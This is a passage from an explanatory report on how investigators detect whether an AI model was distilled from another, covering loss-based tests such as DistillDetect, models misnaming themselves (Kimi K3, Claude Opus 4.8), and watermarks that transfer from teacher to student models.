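Jang and colleagues ran the same method on their own student models and got worse results. It detected 11 of 19 students trained for mathematics. It made 3 false detections when the base model was left out, compared with none in the original experiment, and 10 when the teacher was left out. Among students trained for conversation, it detected 13 of 19, with 5 false detections when the base model was left out and 12 when the teacher was.

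DistillDetect was less reliable on everyday conversation when tested on two of R1's public students with ten candidate teachers. It identified R1 as the teacher of both students on each of two sets of mathematics questions, but of neither on one set of conversation prompts and of only one on the other. Code prompts had worked for the controlled students, so a change of subject does not always make the method fail. But an investigator who does not know what kind of answers a developer collected should test several subjects.

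### What happens without the reasoning trace

The method failed almost completely when Rawat and colleagues gave it only R1's final answers. They also sorted each of the ten candidates' scores from highest to lowest and checked which candidate, among them Claude, o1 and o3, had the highest score at each rank. R1 led at 97.2% of ranks with the full traces and at 0.5% without them.

One reason is that the final answers contain much less text. R1's responses to one set of questions averaged about 5,090 words with the reasoning trace and 284 without it. But a smaller sample alone would only make the score noisier, and R1 would still have led sometimes. The drop to almost nothing suggests that the student moved away from R1's bare answers. Because a student of R1 has learned to reason at length before it answers, a short, polished solution immediately after the question may be less likely under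 the student than under its base model. R1's score would then fall below those of other candidates.

In this experiment, the student learned from different text from what the investigator could see. If a developer collected only summaries and final answers, the student would learn from the same kind of text that an outside tester can collect. It is hard to predict from the main experiments whether the score would then find a closed teacher, because their teachers were all open models whose full output is visible. The worst case for an outsider is a developer who somehow obtained the full traces of a model whose owner hides them.

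### Odd characters in o1 and o3

OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 hide their full traces, but they have a habit that survives in the visible text. Rawat and colleagues noticed that their answers use distinctive special characters. To test whether a student had picked these up, they prepared two copies of each o1 answer. One kept the special characters as they were, in Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all writing systems. The other used only ASCII, an older set of 128 basic characters, and replaced each special character with a code. A bullet point, for example, became \u2022. The measure is

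gap = normalised loss on the ASCII copy − normalised loss on the Unicode copy

where normalised loss is the student's loss minus the reference's. A student that has learned o1's characters should predict the Unicode copy unusually well, which makes the gap positive.

They trained four small models on o1's summarised reasoning and final answers to 1,000 questions. Their controls were nine models from Meta and Google that they did not expect to have learned from o1 or o3. Each test used 100 answers.

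| Model tested | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four students of o1 | Their own base models | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Four Llama controls | Earlier Llama models | −0.008 to 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-trained | Gemma-2-9B, instruction-trained | 0.037 |
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-trained | Gemma-2-27B, instruction-trained | 0.007 |
| Gemma-3-27B, base | Gemma-2-27B, base | 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-trained | Gemma-1.1-7B, instruction-trained | −0.073 |
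| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | 0.831 |

All four students tested positive, but so did the three Gemma-3 controls. The p-value for Gemma-3-12B was 5 × 10⁻¹¹, which would look conclusive in an accusation. Rawat and colleagues argue that a test on 100 answers can detect even a trivial gap, so the size of the gap matters more than its significance. The smallest gap among the students was more than 50% larger than the largest among the controls.

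The Gemma-2 result weakens that argument. Its gap moved by 0.073 in the negative direction from one generation to the next, as far as the largest positive movement that training on o1 produced. Ordinary development can evidently change how a model handles special characters by that much, and nine controls are too few to rule out an equally large change in the positive direction. The comparison was also easier for the students, since each differed from its reference only by the o1 answers.

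The gap for DeepSeek-R1 is about 13 times the largest gap among the students. This could mean that R1 was exposed to far more of o1's text than 1,000 answers, or it could reflect how different R1 is from its reference, a much smaller and older model. The researchers treat the measure as a cue, not as evidence that can stand alone.

### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied DistillDetect to three models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. OpenAI helped fund the research, and its models are involved in two of these cases.

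For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, the researchers had a good reference in QwQ-32B-Preview. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on both prompt sets, well ahead of the next candidate. The score cannot show which model was trained on the other's outputs, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, between Alibaba's releases of the preview in November 2024 and the finished QwQ-32B in March 2025. The researchers say this raises the possibility that Alibaba used R1's outputs. The two QwQ releases may also differ in other ways that brought QwQ closer to R1, such as longer reinforcement learning on the same kinds of problems.

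For DeepSeek-R1, the reference was DeepSeek-MoE-16B, and o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. Together with the character gap, this is consistent with the accusation that DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, a later and much larger model than the reference, so the comparison covers everything that changed between the reference and R1. Those changes include the sources of pretraining text, and by then the web contained a lot of text from OpenAI's models.

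GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open models, had no suitable reference. The researchers used GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, mainly to illustrate what happens without one. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest as possible teachers. That may be because OpenAI trained GPT-OSS with help from o1, which had also influenced R1 and QwQ. This explanation is at least as plausible as OpenAI having distilled the two Chinese models. If it is right, the test picked out relatives of the real teacher, o1. o1 itself ranked low, and the researchers point out that a model with hidden traces will always score lower than it should.

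The researchers describe all three results as preliminary. They validated their method on students that learned from one teacher by supervised fine-tuning and received no training afterwards. A developer may use several teachers at several stages. It may also have one model rewrite another's answers before training on them, and the researchers do not know which of the two models their method would name in that case.

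### Why frontier models are the hardest case

DistillDetect works best on small open models whose base models are published and whose teachers show their reasoning. Disputes involving frontier models lack most of these conditions. The teacher is usually a closed model, such as Claude or GPT, whose full reasoning traces outsiders cannot obtain. The method also needs the probabilities that the suspect and the reference model assign to text neither of them wrote, so in practice the developer must have released the weights of both.

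Even when an earlier version is available, it may have seen the teacher too. An investigator testing whether Kimi K3 learned from Claude would naturally use an earlier Kimi model as the reference. In the ATLAS study, however, Kimi K2.6 already resembled Claude more than it resembled GPT or Gemini. If K2.6 had also learned from Claude, subtracting its loss would remove part of the effect the investigator was looking for. A developer that distils the same teacher for every release would leave no clean reference after the first.

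The owner of a closed teacher is in a better position because it has the full traces and can also reverse the comparison by scoring the suspect's answers under the teacher. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* does this with a test called DistillTrace, which converts the probability p of each token to log(p / (1 − p)) and averages the results over each answer. It then compares these averages, prompt by prompt, with the baseline from the independent reference models, and tests whether the differences are consistently positive. The owner needs neither the suspect's probabilities nor an earlier checkpoint.

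The baseline is essential. When Rawat and colleagues scored the students' answers under each teacher without one, they identified the right teacher for all seven of Llama's students, two of Qwen's six and none of GPT-OSS's six. The owner must therefore find independent models that resemble the suspect in every respect except exposure to the teacher. If the teacher is closed, other laboratories cannot check the result unless the owner gives them the teacher's probabilities.

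## What does it prove when a model says it is another model?

Asking a chatbot who made it requires no token probabilities, earlier checkpoint or list of candidate teachers, and the public finds the answer more persuasive than any statistical test. After Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, users noticed that it sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* presents this as a signal that Moonshot had trained the model on data from Anthropic. A student model learns to reproduce its teacher's answers, so one trained on Claude's answers may learn to call itself Claude. But a wrong name is evidence of distillation only if models that were not trained on the teacher's answers give that name less often.

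### How common wrong names are

Two surveys in 2026 measured how often models misname themselves. In March, a researcher sent 102 models 56 requests each, consisting of questions such as "What is your name?", greetings such as "hi", and Chinese translations. The researcher left out 25 more models that were available only from providers that add hidden instructions, which can supply a name or mask one. At least 36 of the 102 said they were a different model at least once. The rate was 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and 39% for Kimi K2.5.

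A larger survey in August asked 190 models eight short questions in each of eight languages, repeating each question five times, for 320 answers per model. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Across all models, about 8% of answers contained a wrong name, so a minority of models produced most of the wrong names.

The share of models that give a wrong name at least once depends on how often the tester asks. A model that gives a wrong name in one answer out of 200 has about a 24% chance of doing so at least once in 56 requests, and about an 80% chance in 320 requests. When thousands of people question a new model, somebody will probably get a wrong name even if the model almost always gives the right one.

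A wrong name is more informative when a model gives it consistently. In the August survey, 95 to 100% of the wrong names from Kimi K2 and K2.5 were Claude. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers but spread them over more than a dozen identities, which looks more like a model that never learned a name. The Instruct versions of OLMo consistently called themselves ChatGPT. The training data for Olmo 3 Instruct included answers from OpenAI's models, which explains part of this.

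Leading questions are less useful. The August survey also asked models "Are you X?" for ten real names, and for three invented ones to test how readily a model agrees to any name. More models said yes to Qwen than to any other name, and almost none said yes to Mistral or Llama.

### Claude gives wrong names too

In the March survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in response to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in response to another. Within hours of Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, people who asked it in Chinese what model it was reported that it had called itself Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name for Alibaba's Qwen. A commentator accused Anthropic of distilling Qwen.

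Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen?*, thinks Chinese text on the web is a more likely reason than distillation for Claude calling itself Qwen. Qwen's answers and self-introductions are common there, and a short question in Chinese could lead Claude to produce one. Some users may also have bought access from a reseller that secretly forwarded their questions to Qwen, although one user reported the same answer from Anthropic's official API.

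Gjorgjievski's main argument against distillation is that the answers changed between runs and languages, whereas a real trace of distillation would probably appear every time. This argument is weak because sampling makes any model's answers vary. His standard would also clear Kimi K2.5 of distillation, since it gave a wrong name in only 39% of its answers in March. It matters more that users of Opus 4.8 got several different names, including Qwen, DeepSeek and Claude.

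The August survey confirmed that Opus 4.8 sometimes misnamed itself, but only when asked in Chinese. The rate was about the same through Anthropic's API, OpenRouter (a service that sells access to many companies' models) and Amazon, but significantly higher through Google's cloud service. Even a legitimate host can therefore affect how often a model misnames itself.

Kimi's answers alone don't prove that Moonshot distilled Claude. If they did, Claude's answers would prove that Anthropic distilled Qwen and DeepSeek. Distillation is still a better explanation for Kimi than for Claude, because Kimi K2.5 gave wrong names far more often than the median model, nearly always chose Claude, and did so in English, the language in which wrong names are rarest.

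### Where else a wrong name can come from

Apart from distillation, the most general explanation for a model's claim to be another model is AI text on the web. A model learns from its pretraining text how AI assistants sound and what they call themselves. ChatGPT is mentioned 62.8 million times in OLMo 3's pretraining data, and DeepSeek 65,831 times. This explains why, for years, models that misidentified themselves usually said they were ChatGPT, and why a model's answer can depend on the language of the question.

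Developers normally correct a model that gives the wrong name by training it to give its own. If this identity training is weak, the model can still give a wrong name that it learned in earlier training. Qwen2.5 models, for example, often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, which suggests that Alibaba had concentrated its identity training on Chinese.

Identity training can also hide a name that a model learned from its teacher. Gopala Krishna and Jain tested 16 models with *Stemma*, which is unrelated to the tracing method of the same name mentioned earlier. One AI model questions the tested model indirectly, for example by hiding the identity question in a story or a picture, and then asks up to three increasingly direct follow-ups. A second AI model judges the conversation. Depending on the model, the tested models directly claimed a false identity in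 0% to 82% of conversations.

The rate for Kimi fell from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and for Qwen from 74% in Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% in Qwen3.6-Plus. Gopala Krishna and Jain suspect that stronger identity training caused the drops but have not confirmed it. Kimi's writing still resembled Claude's, since ATLAS attributed most of K2.6's texts to the Claude family. Developers can apparently correct the name a model gives while leaving much of its resemblance to another model.

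The fourth explanation is that the user was talking to a different model. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers that may route requests for an expensive model to a cheaper one, which could easily explain why a customer who paid for Claude got answers from Qwen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 24 endpoints (addresses where customers' programs send requests for a named model) and warns that even a statistical match with a specific substitute is evidence, but not proof, that the substitute is answering.

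When Kimi calls itself Claude on Moonshot's own service, other software might be the cause. As China-US Focus points out, Moonshot's API is compatible with Anthropic's, so users can run Kimi inside tools designed for Claude. Such a tool may send hidden instructions telling the model it is Claude, and a screenshot would not show them.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and users soon reported that it introduced itself as Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* had already attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. A White House adviser soon accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build K3, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026).

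When Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, asked K3 about its identity, it called itself Claude in about 15% of 48 answers. The Qwen and GPT models he used for comparison never did. Most of K3's wrong answers came from a single phrasing of the question.

He also used prefilling, writing the first words of K3's reply and letting the model continue. K3 then produced identifiers such as claude-opus-4-5-20251101, which programs use to request a particular version of Claude from Anthropic's API. Claude models do not describe themselves this way. These identifiers appear in API logs but not in ordinary chat transcripts, so Moonshot may have trained K3 on logs of Claude's answers without removing the identifiers.

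K3 could also have learned these identifiers without being distilled from Claude. They appear in public documentation and in the code of programs that use Claude, and K3 came out months after Opus 4.5, so its training data could easily have included them. K3 reportedly produced identifiers for Claude but not for other companies' models, which counts somewhat against this explanation because public code also contains many of OpenAI's identifiers. A better control would be to give the same opening words to several models as recent as K3 that nobody suspects of learning from Claude.

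Other researchers then asked whether K3 had taken on Claude's personality as well as its name. If K3 had learned Claude as a separate character, telling it "You are Claude" should bring that character out. The researchers gave seven models such instructions and compared their behaviour.

With no instructions, K3 called itself Kimi six times out of ten and Claude four times. When told that it was Claude, it agreed only five times out of ten, although most models accepted almost any identity. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, agreed all ten times that it was Kimi. The instruction also barely changed K3's style. K3 used phrases like "I want to be direct with you" in 11% of its answers with or without the instruction, compared with 88% for Sonnet 4.6 and none for GPT-5.2. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, used them in 12% of its answers without the instruction and 42% when told that it was Claude.

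K3 almost never lied in scenarios that rewarded lying, but neither did Claude or GPT-5.2, so its honesty is not evidence of Claude's influence in particular. The researchers who tested K3's personality concluded that any Claude text in its training had merged into its ordinary character. That fits poorly with the study by Desai and colleagues, whose detectors misclassified most of K3's texts as Claude's. But the two studies covered different kinds of writing, and the personality researchers had picked their telltale phrases by hand.

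On July 20, three days after the first run, K3 called itself Kimi ten times out of ten, and none of 40 new answers named Claude. The researchers suspect that Moonshot changed something in its service. An investigator who relies on self-identification therefore has to save dated answers quickly or test the model's weights privately. Moonshot had promised to publish K3's weights by July 27.

On July 21, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, told reporters that K3's gains came from original work on its architecture and not from distilling an existing model (Li 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The report contains no explanation from him of why K3 called itself Claude. A developer can do original work on a model's architecture and also train the model on Claude's answers.

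Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, joked that distilling Fable would have meant building a frontier model in a record 15 days. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* gives his dates as July 1 for Fable and July 15 for K3. But Anthropic announced Fable 5 on June 9, more than five weeks before July 15. Xia's argument also applies only to Fable, and the identifier Greenblatt elicited belongs to Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous autumn.

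### Learning a name from answers that never mention it

One objection to treating a wrong name as evidence is that a competent developer would replace "Claude" with "Kimi" in the training data. A 2026 experiment tested whether removing the names is enough to stop a model from claiming to be another. The researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday prompts from several teacher models and deleted every example that mentioned an AI model or laboratory. They fine-tuned open models on what remained, then asked each model 22 questions about its identity, repeating each question eight times. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on human-written answers to the same prompts.

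The table shows how often the base version of OLMo-3-32B identified itself as GPT or Claude.

| Training | Called itself GPT | Called itself Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Answers written by people | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| Answers from GPT-4o | 70.5% | not reported |
| Answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | not reported | 52.8% |

The students had learned to call themselves Claude even though the answers they were trained on never contained the word. This resembles subliminal learning, but the mechanism is probably different. The students had already learned in pretraining what Claude's writing looks like and what its author calls itself, so training them to write that way also made them more likely to use the name.

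Two other results support this. The effect was stronger in models with more recent pretraining data, which contains more AI text, and absent in the older Pythia model. Having another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers as clipped "caveman" speech without formatting also removed nearly all of the effect in two of three models. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept 28 of its 66 percentage points, so the content of the answers may matter too.

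The experiment weakens the objection, since deleting the names does not stop a student from learning them. It also shows that some names are stronger evidence than others. OLMo answered "Claude" about 19 times as often after training on Sonnet 4's answers as after training on people's. It answered "GPT" only about 1.5 times as often after training on GPT-4o's answers, because it often gave that name after training on people's answers too. These ratios come from one model and one training run per teacher, and a developer's identity training would change them.

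The experiment cannot show how the developer obtained the text. Collections of Claude's answers circulate online, and a developer could train on one without querying Claude. Training on text from another model that writes like Claude might have a similar effect. The name a model gives does not identify the teacher's version either, because the students mostly named older, better-known models in the teacher's family.

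A student that calls itself by its teacher's name also hasn't necessarily taken on the rest of the teacher's behaviour. A large Qwen model called itself Claude in 40.3% of its answers after training on Sonnet 4's outputs, compared with 4.0% after training on answers written by people. Asked about Taiwan, the model trained on Sonnet 4's outputs still said in all five answers that the island was an inalienable part of China, while Sonnet 4 called its status contested.

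### How much each kind of answer should count

An investigator should give most weight to answers that are hard to explain without exposure to one particular teacher. From strongest to weakest, the main kinds are:

1. The model produces specific details about one rival, such as K3's dated Claude identifiers, and comparable models do not produce them under the same test. This is a good reason to suspect training on labelled outputs, although public code remains a possible source.
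2. The model often gives the same rival's name, in several languages and phrasings, on the developer's own service or from its released weights. Kimi K2.5 comes close to this. It makes training on that rival's text more likely, but not necessarily text that the developer collected from the rival.
3. The model consistently calls itself ChatGPT. This counts for much less, because models can learn that name from the web.
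4. The model gives wrong names rarely, in only one language, or from several companies. Claude Opus 4.8 belongs here, and web text or weak identity training explains its answers at least as well as distillation.
5. The model agrees when a question or an instruction suggests a name. This mostly measures how easily it accepts suggestions.
6. A screenshot shows a wrong name from a reseller or an unknown tool. It counts for almost nothing until someone gets the same answer directly from the developer's service.

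If a model gives its own name correctly, that is very weak evidence that it was not distilled. K3 gave its own name every time after three days, and in the fine-tuning experiment, training on answers from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro barely changed how often OLMo gave the teacher's name.

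## Can a developer plant a mark that students will carry?

Step headings, odd characters and names reach a student by accident, so an investigator has to estimate how often a model unconnected to the teacher would show them too. The teacher's owner can avoid much of that uncertainty by deliberately adding a pattern. Researchers tried this first on image classifiers. In 2020 Sablayrolles and colleagues altered training images so that any classifier trained on them would carry a detectable trace, and called such data radioactive. A year later Jia and colleagues described entangled watermarks, in which a classifier is trained to give a secret response to specially altered images. The training makes the classifier use the same internal features for altered and ordinary images, so a thief who copies its answers to ordinary images tends to copy the secret response as well.

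### Green and red tokens

The most common mark for language models is a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of tokens. Most later work builds on the version Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before each token, the teacher's software combines a secret key with the last few tokens, called the window, and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the logit of every green token and samples as usual. The same key and window always give the same split, so the owner can reconstruct it later, but it looks random to anyone without the key.

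In the earlier toy example, "So", "Therefore" and "Thus" had probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Suppose "Therefore" is green and the other two are red. With δ = 1, the logit of "Therefore" rises from 1 to 2, equal to that of "So", and the probabilities become 47%, 47% and 6%. After a different window, "So" might be green instead, which keeps the teacher from overusing any one word.

To look for the mark, the owner counts green tokens. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, give the usual score:

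z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is how far G exceeds the number expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of G by chance alone.

Suppose a quarter of tokens are green by chance and a student has picked up a faint version of the mark, so that 27% of its tokens are green. In 1,000 tokens it produces 270 green ones, compared with 250 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 13.7, so z is about 1.5, and unmarked text would score at least that high about 7% of the time. In 10,000 tokens the student produces 2,700 green ones, compared with 2,500 expected by chance, and z is about 4.6. Unmarked text would reach that about twice in a million tries. If the share of green tokens stays at 27%, z grows with the square root of the text's length.

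### How the mark reaches a student

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether students lean this way at all, and brought the term "radioactivity" to language models. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, wrote 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, with a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list. The researchers then trained a Llama-1 model on mixtures in which 0% to 100% of the text carried the mark. Students trained on marked text were about as capable as those trained on unmarked text.

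The students did favor green tokens, but far more weakly than the teacher, whose mark was detectable in about 100 tokens. A student learns to favor green tokens only after the windows it saw in training, because each window has its own green list and learning one list doesn't help the student predict another.

It therefore helps to choose which tokens to score. Suppose the student in the example learned the lean toward green tokens for only a tenth of the windows it writes, and picks a green token 45% of the time after those windows and 25% of the time after the rest. Its overall green rate is 27%. Among 1,000 tokens, 100 follow a learned window, and 45 of those are green, compared with the 25 expected by chance. Scoring only those 100 raises z from 1.5 to 4.6, because the surplus is still 20 tokens but the other 900 no longer add noise.

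An owner cannot know exactly which windows the student learned, but can make good guesses. If the suspect's weights are public, the owner feeds it marked text and checks at each position whether the token it predicts next is green. If the suspect returns only text, the owner prompts it and scores only the windows that occur in the teacher's marked output. Both methods are much stronger if the owner has a log of the answers that the suspect's developer collected. The table shows how little of the training text had to be marked in each case.

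| What the teacher's owner has | Marked share of training text | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect's weights and the log | 1% | below 10⁻³⁰ |
| Suspect's text and the log | 1% | below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Suspect's weights, no log | 5% | below 10⁻⁵ |
| Suspect's text, no log | 10% | below 10⁻⁵ |

The text-only tests took about 10,000 queries. The log in the table is also ideal, because it contains only answers that the student trained on. If a developer uses many accounts to avoid detection, the owner's log will contain mostly other customers' answers. When only 0.1% of the logged text had gone into the student's training, the test on the student's weights gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁶, roughly what the owner could get without a log.

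Detection also depends on what the student is tested on. In a separate experiment, a student trained on marked English text gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, but between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻² in four other languages, where few of the windows it had learned appeared.

### Why repeated text must go first

The z-score treats each token as an independent draw, but repeated tokens are not independent. Suppose a model that was not trained on the teacher's text ends its answers with the same phrase, so that 1,000 of its 10,000 tokens are the same token after the same window. The key colours that combination only once. If it is green, which happens one time in four, all 1,000 tokens count as green and the model's z-score is about 17. The owner must therefore count each combination of window and token only once.

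Sander and colleagues found that this precaution was not enough, because their prompts contained marked text and models often copy phrases from their prompts. For students that had never trained on marked text, the p-value should have averaged 0.5. When the researchers scored text that these students generated, it averaged less than 10⁻³⁰, so the test would have falsely flagged them with apparent certainty. When the researchers also skipped every window that had already appeared in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42.

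### Watermarks that keep the teacher's probabilities

A green list distorts the teacher's probabilities, and a large δ makes its answers worse. Other watermarks leave the probabilities unchanged and replace the random draw. In the Gumbel-max method, the key and the window determine a number R between 0 and 1 for every token, and the software picks the token with the highest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

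Suppose "So", "Therefore" and "Thus" get an R of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6. Raised to the powers 1/0.67, 1/0.24 and 1/0.09, these become about 0.36, 0.64 and 0.003, so the software picks "Therefore". Over many windows, it picks words in proportion to the model's probabilities. But the chosen tokens tend to have a high R, which the owner can check by adding up −ln(1 − R) over the text. An unmarked token adds 1 on average, while "Therefore" adds 2.3 here.

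Gumbel-max always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which is a nuisance for users. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by switching at random between two keys. The paper also tests whether students inherit three watermarks of this kind: Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text. Google uses SynthID-Text, which picks tokens by a knockout tournament between candidates, in its Gemini chatbots. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and it wrote reasoning traces for 5,000 mathematics problems. For each watermark, 2,000 to 2,400 traces passed a quality filter, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them.

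All three marks transferred to the students. For TextSeal, the p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the test gave more weight to positions where the model had a real choice of token. Students trained on marked traces did about as well on school mathematics as those trained on unmarked traces. The researchers had access to the student's weights and tested it on the same traces it had trained on, which is the easiest case for an owner trying to detect a mark.

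Pan and colleagues trained a Llama model on 200,000 answers from a watermarked teacher, then scored a million tokens that the student wrote in response to unrelated prompts. A green-list watermark was unmistakable when the list depended on one preceding token. With two preceding tokens, the median p-value was about 10⁻²³, and with three it was 0.14, which is not statistically significant. SynthID-Text was already undetectable with two preceding tokens, at a p-value of 0.58. Longer sequences of preceding tokens recur less often in the training text, so the student has fewer chances to learn what follows each one. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) likewise reports that a model needs many more examples to learn a watermark that barely distorts the text.

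The two results are compatible, since one test ran the student's weights on its own training data and the other used only fresh text. The difference matters for Claude because future Claude models will carry a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic adopted it to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and the announcement does not mention distillation. If a rival trained on marked Claude answers and released its weights, Anthropic could run something close to the *TextSeal* test, provided it could find those answers in its logs. If the rival offered only an API, Pan's results suggest that the mark might be too faint to detect.

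Anthropic also says the watermark is sparser in code and factual text, where there is often only one correct token. A rival collecting answers to programming questions would therefore get less of the mark per token than one collecting essays.

### Choosing the tokens that students learn from

An ordinary green list raises every green token by the same amount, including many that a student would hardly notice. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead ask which token, if a student trained on it, would most increase the student's tendency to write green tokens. The owner does not know what the student will be, so a small proxy model stands in for it. Working out the effect of training for every possible token would be too slow, but an approximation gives a simple formula for the amount to add to each token's logit, up to a multiplier that sets the strength:

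Δ = q × (1 − L) for a green token, and Δ = −q × L for a red one

Here q is the proxy's probability for the token and L is the proxy's total probability for all green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "So" 67%, "Therefore" 24% and "Thus" 9%, and the last two are green. L is then 0.33, and the adjustments are −0.22 for "So", +0.16 for "Therefore" and +0.06 for "Thus". "Therefore" gets a larger increase than "Thus" because its proxy probability is higher. When the proxy gives one token nearly all the probability, all the adjustments are close to zero, so the mark seldom forces a token that makes no sense.

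The researchers compared this with an ordinary green list in three areas, using students of 3 billion parameters, only some of which were from the proxy's family. In each area, the owner tested the student on newly generated marked text instead of the student's exact training data.

- On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01 where the green list gave 0.09, with the teacher's accuracy held equal.
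- On OASST1, a collection of open-ended conversations, it gave a stronger mark for the same loss of quality, measured by how probable the original teacher found the marked text.
- On MBPP, a set of programming tasks, it again gave a stronger mark at the same quality, measured by how often the teacher's code ran correctly.

When the owner had the student's exact training data, the advantage mostly disappeared on MBPP. It also disappeared on GSM8K when the student came from a different family than the proxy.

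A p-value of 0.01 is modest evidence for an accusation. In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues tested the method as a detector on 100 students trained on marked GSM8K answers and 100 trained on unmarked ones. In the hardest condition, the owner sees only text and the student is from another family. With a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked students, the new method caught 55% of the marked ones and the green list caught 24%.

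Marking made the teacher considerably less accurate. At the strength used in that experiment, the teacher solved 67% of the problems, compared with 66% under the green list. It solved about 80% at a weaker setting and 52% at a stronger one. No company would sell answers that much worse to all its customers. The researchers suggest marking only the answers to requests that look like an attempt to copy the model, but then the student trains on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers, and the mark weakens as the marked share falls.

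### Marks inside the teacher's weights

All the marks so far depend on the software that picks the tokens, so a thief who steals the weights can run them without it. Te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, put the mark in the weights of a few experts, the sub-networks inside a mixture-of-experts model. A secret seed selects three experts and a single green list covering a quarter of the vocabulary. Further training teaches those three experts to favour green tokens, so the model favours them only where its text passes through those experts.

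To test a text, the owner runs it through the marked model to see which positions would have used the secret experts. The owner then counts the green tokens that follow those positions and subtracts the number that the unmarked version of the model would have produced:

z = (green tokens − Σ μ) / √(Σ μ(1 − μ))

where μ is the unmarked model's total probability for green tokens at each position. This correction is needed because the list is the same everywhere, and a text can contain many green words simply because of its subject.

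In the distillation test, two marked teachers, OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each continued 40,000 passages of web text, and a separate Llama-3-8B student was trained on each teacher's output. Llama has no secret experts, but it learned to produce green tokens more often in the contexts where the teacher's secret experts were active. The owner's test flagged 79.2% of the texts written by OLMoE's student and 81.1% of those written by DeepSeek's. For control students trained on the same teachers without the mark, it flagged 1.4% and 1.3%.

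These percentages are for single texts of about 300 tokens, so the evidence against a whole model could be much stronger. The test would flag about 16 of 20 texts from a marked student, compared with fewer than one of 20 from a control. However, one model's texts are not fully independent, because a model that happens to use some of the green words often will do so in every text. The test wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of unmarked text generated by always taking the most probable token. The mark lowered the teachers' benchmark scores by 0.4 points on average and made their text about 14% less predictable to another model.

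In 2026, a group of independent safety researchers proposed a related mark tied to individual neurons. They picked neurons in the teacher that are often, but not constantly, active and gave each one a secret code. The code is a list of 256 tokens, some marked to become slightly more probable and the rest slightly less whenever the neuron is active. They then fine-tuned the teacher to behave this way. To test a suspect, they compared its token probabilities in contexts where the neuron was active and contexts where it was not, and scored the differences against the real code and 1,000 random ones.

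The researchers tested the mark on one pair of models, with Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-1.5B as the student. The test worked when the student was trained on the teacher's full probabilities. When the student was trained only on the teacher's text, as it would be if the teacher were a closed model, the z-score was 2.3, or 1.8 after correcting for patterns in the unmarked teacher's output. Both scores fell short of the researchers' threshold, so the mark has not yet worked in the case that matters most for commercial disputes.

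### Marks in meaning and in judgement

A mark can also be independent of particular words. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes PROSE, which marks the way a model states its conclusions. PROSE reduces a sentence to its concepts and the relations between them, so sentences with different wording can share one structure. The owner writes a private set of structures for one subject. In mathematics, for example, the structures relate a calculation to its result. The owner then fine-tunes the model until its concluding sentences on that subject follow these structures.

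To test a suspect, the owner asks 100 new questions on the subject and has another model judge whether each conclusion matches one of the private structures. From unmarked models, the researchers estimated that chance matches occur at most 2.95% of the time. For a false positive rate of one model in 1,000, the threshold is

100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5

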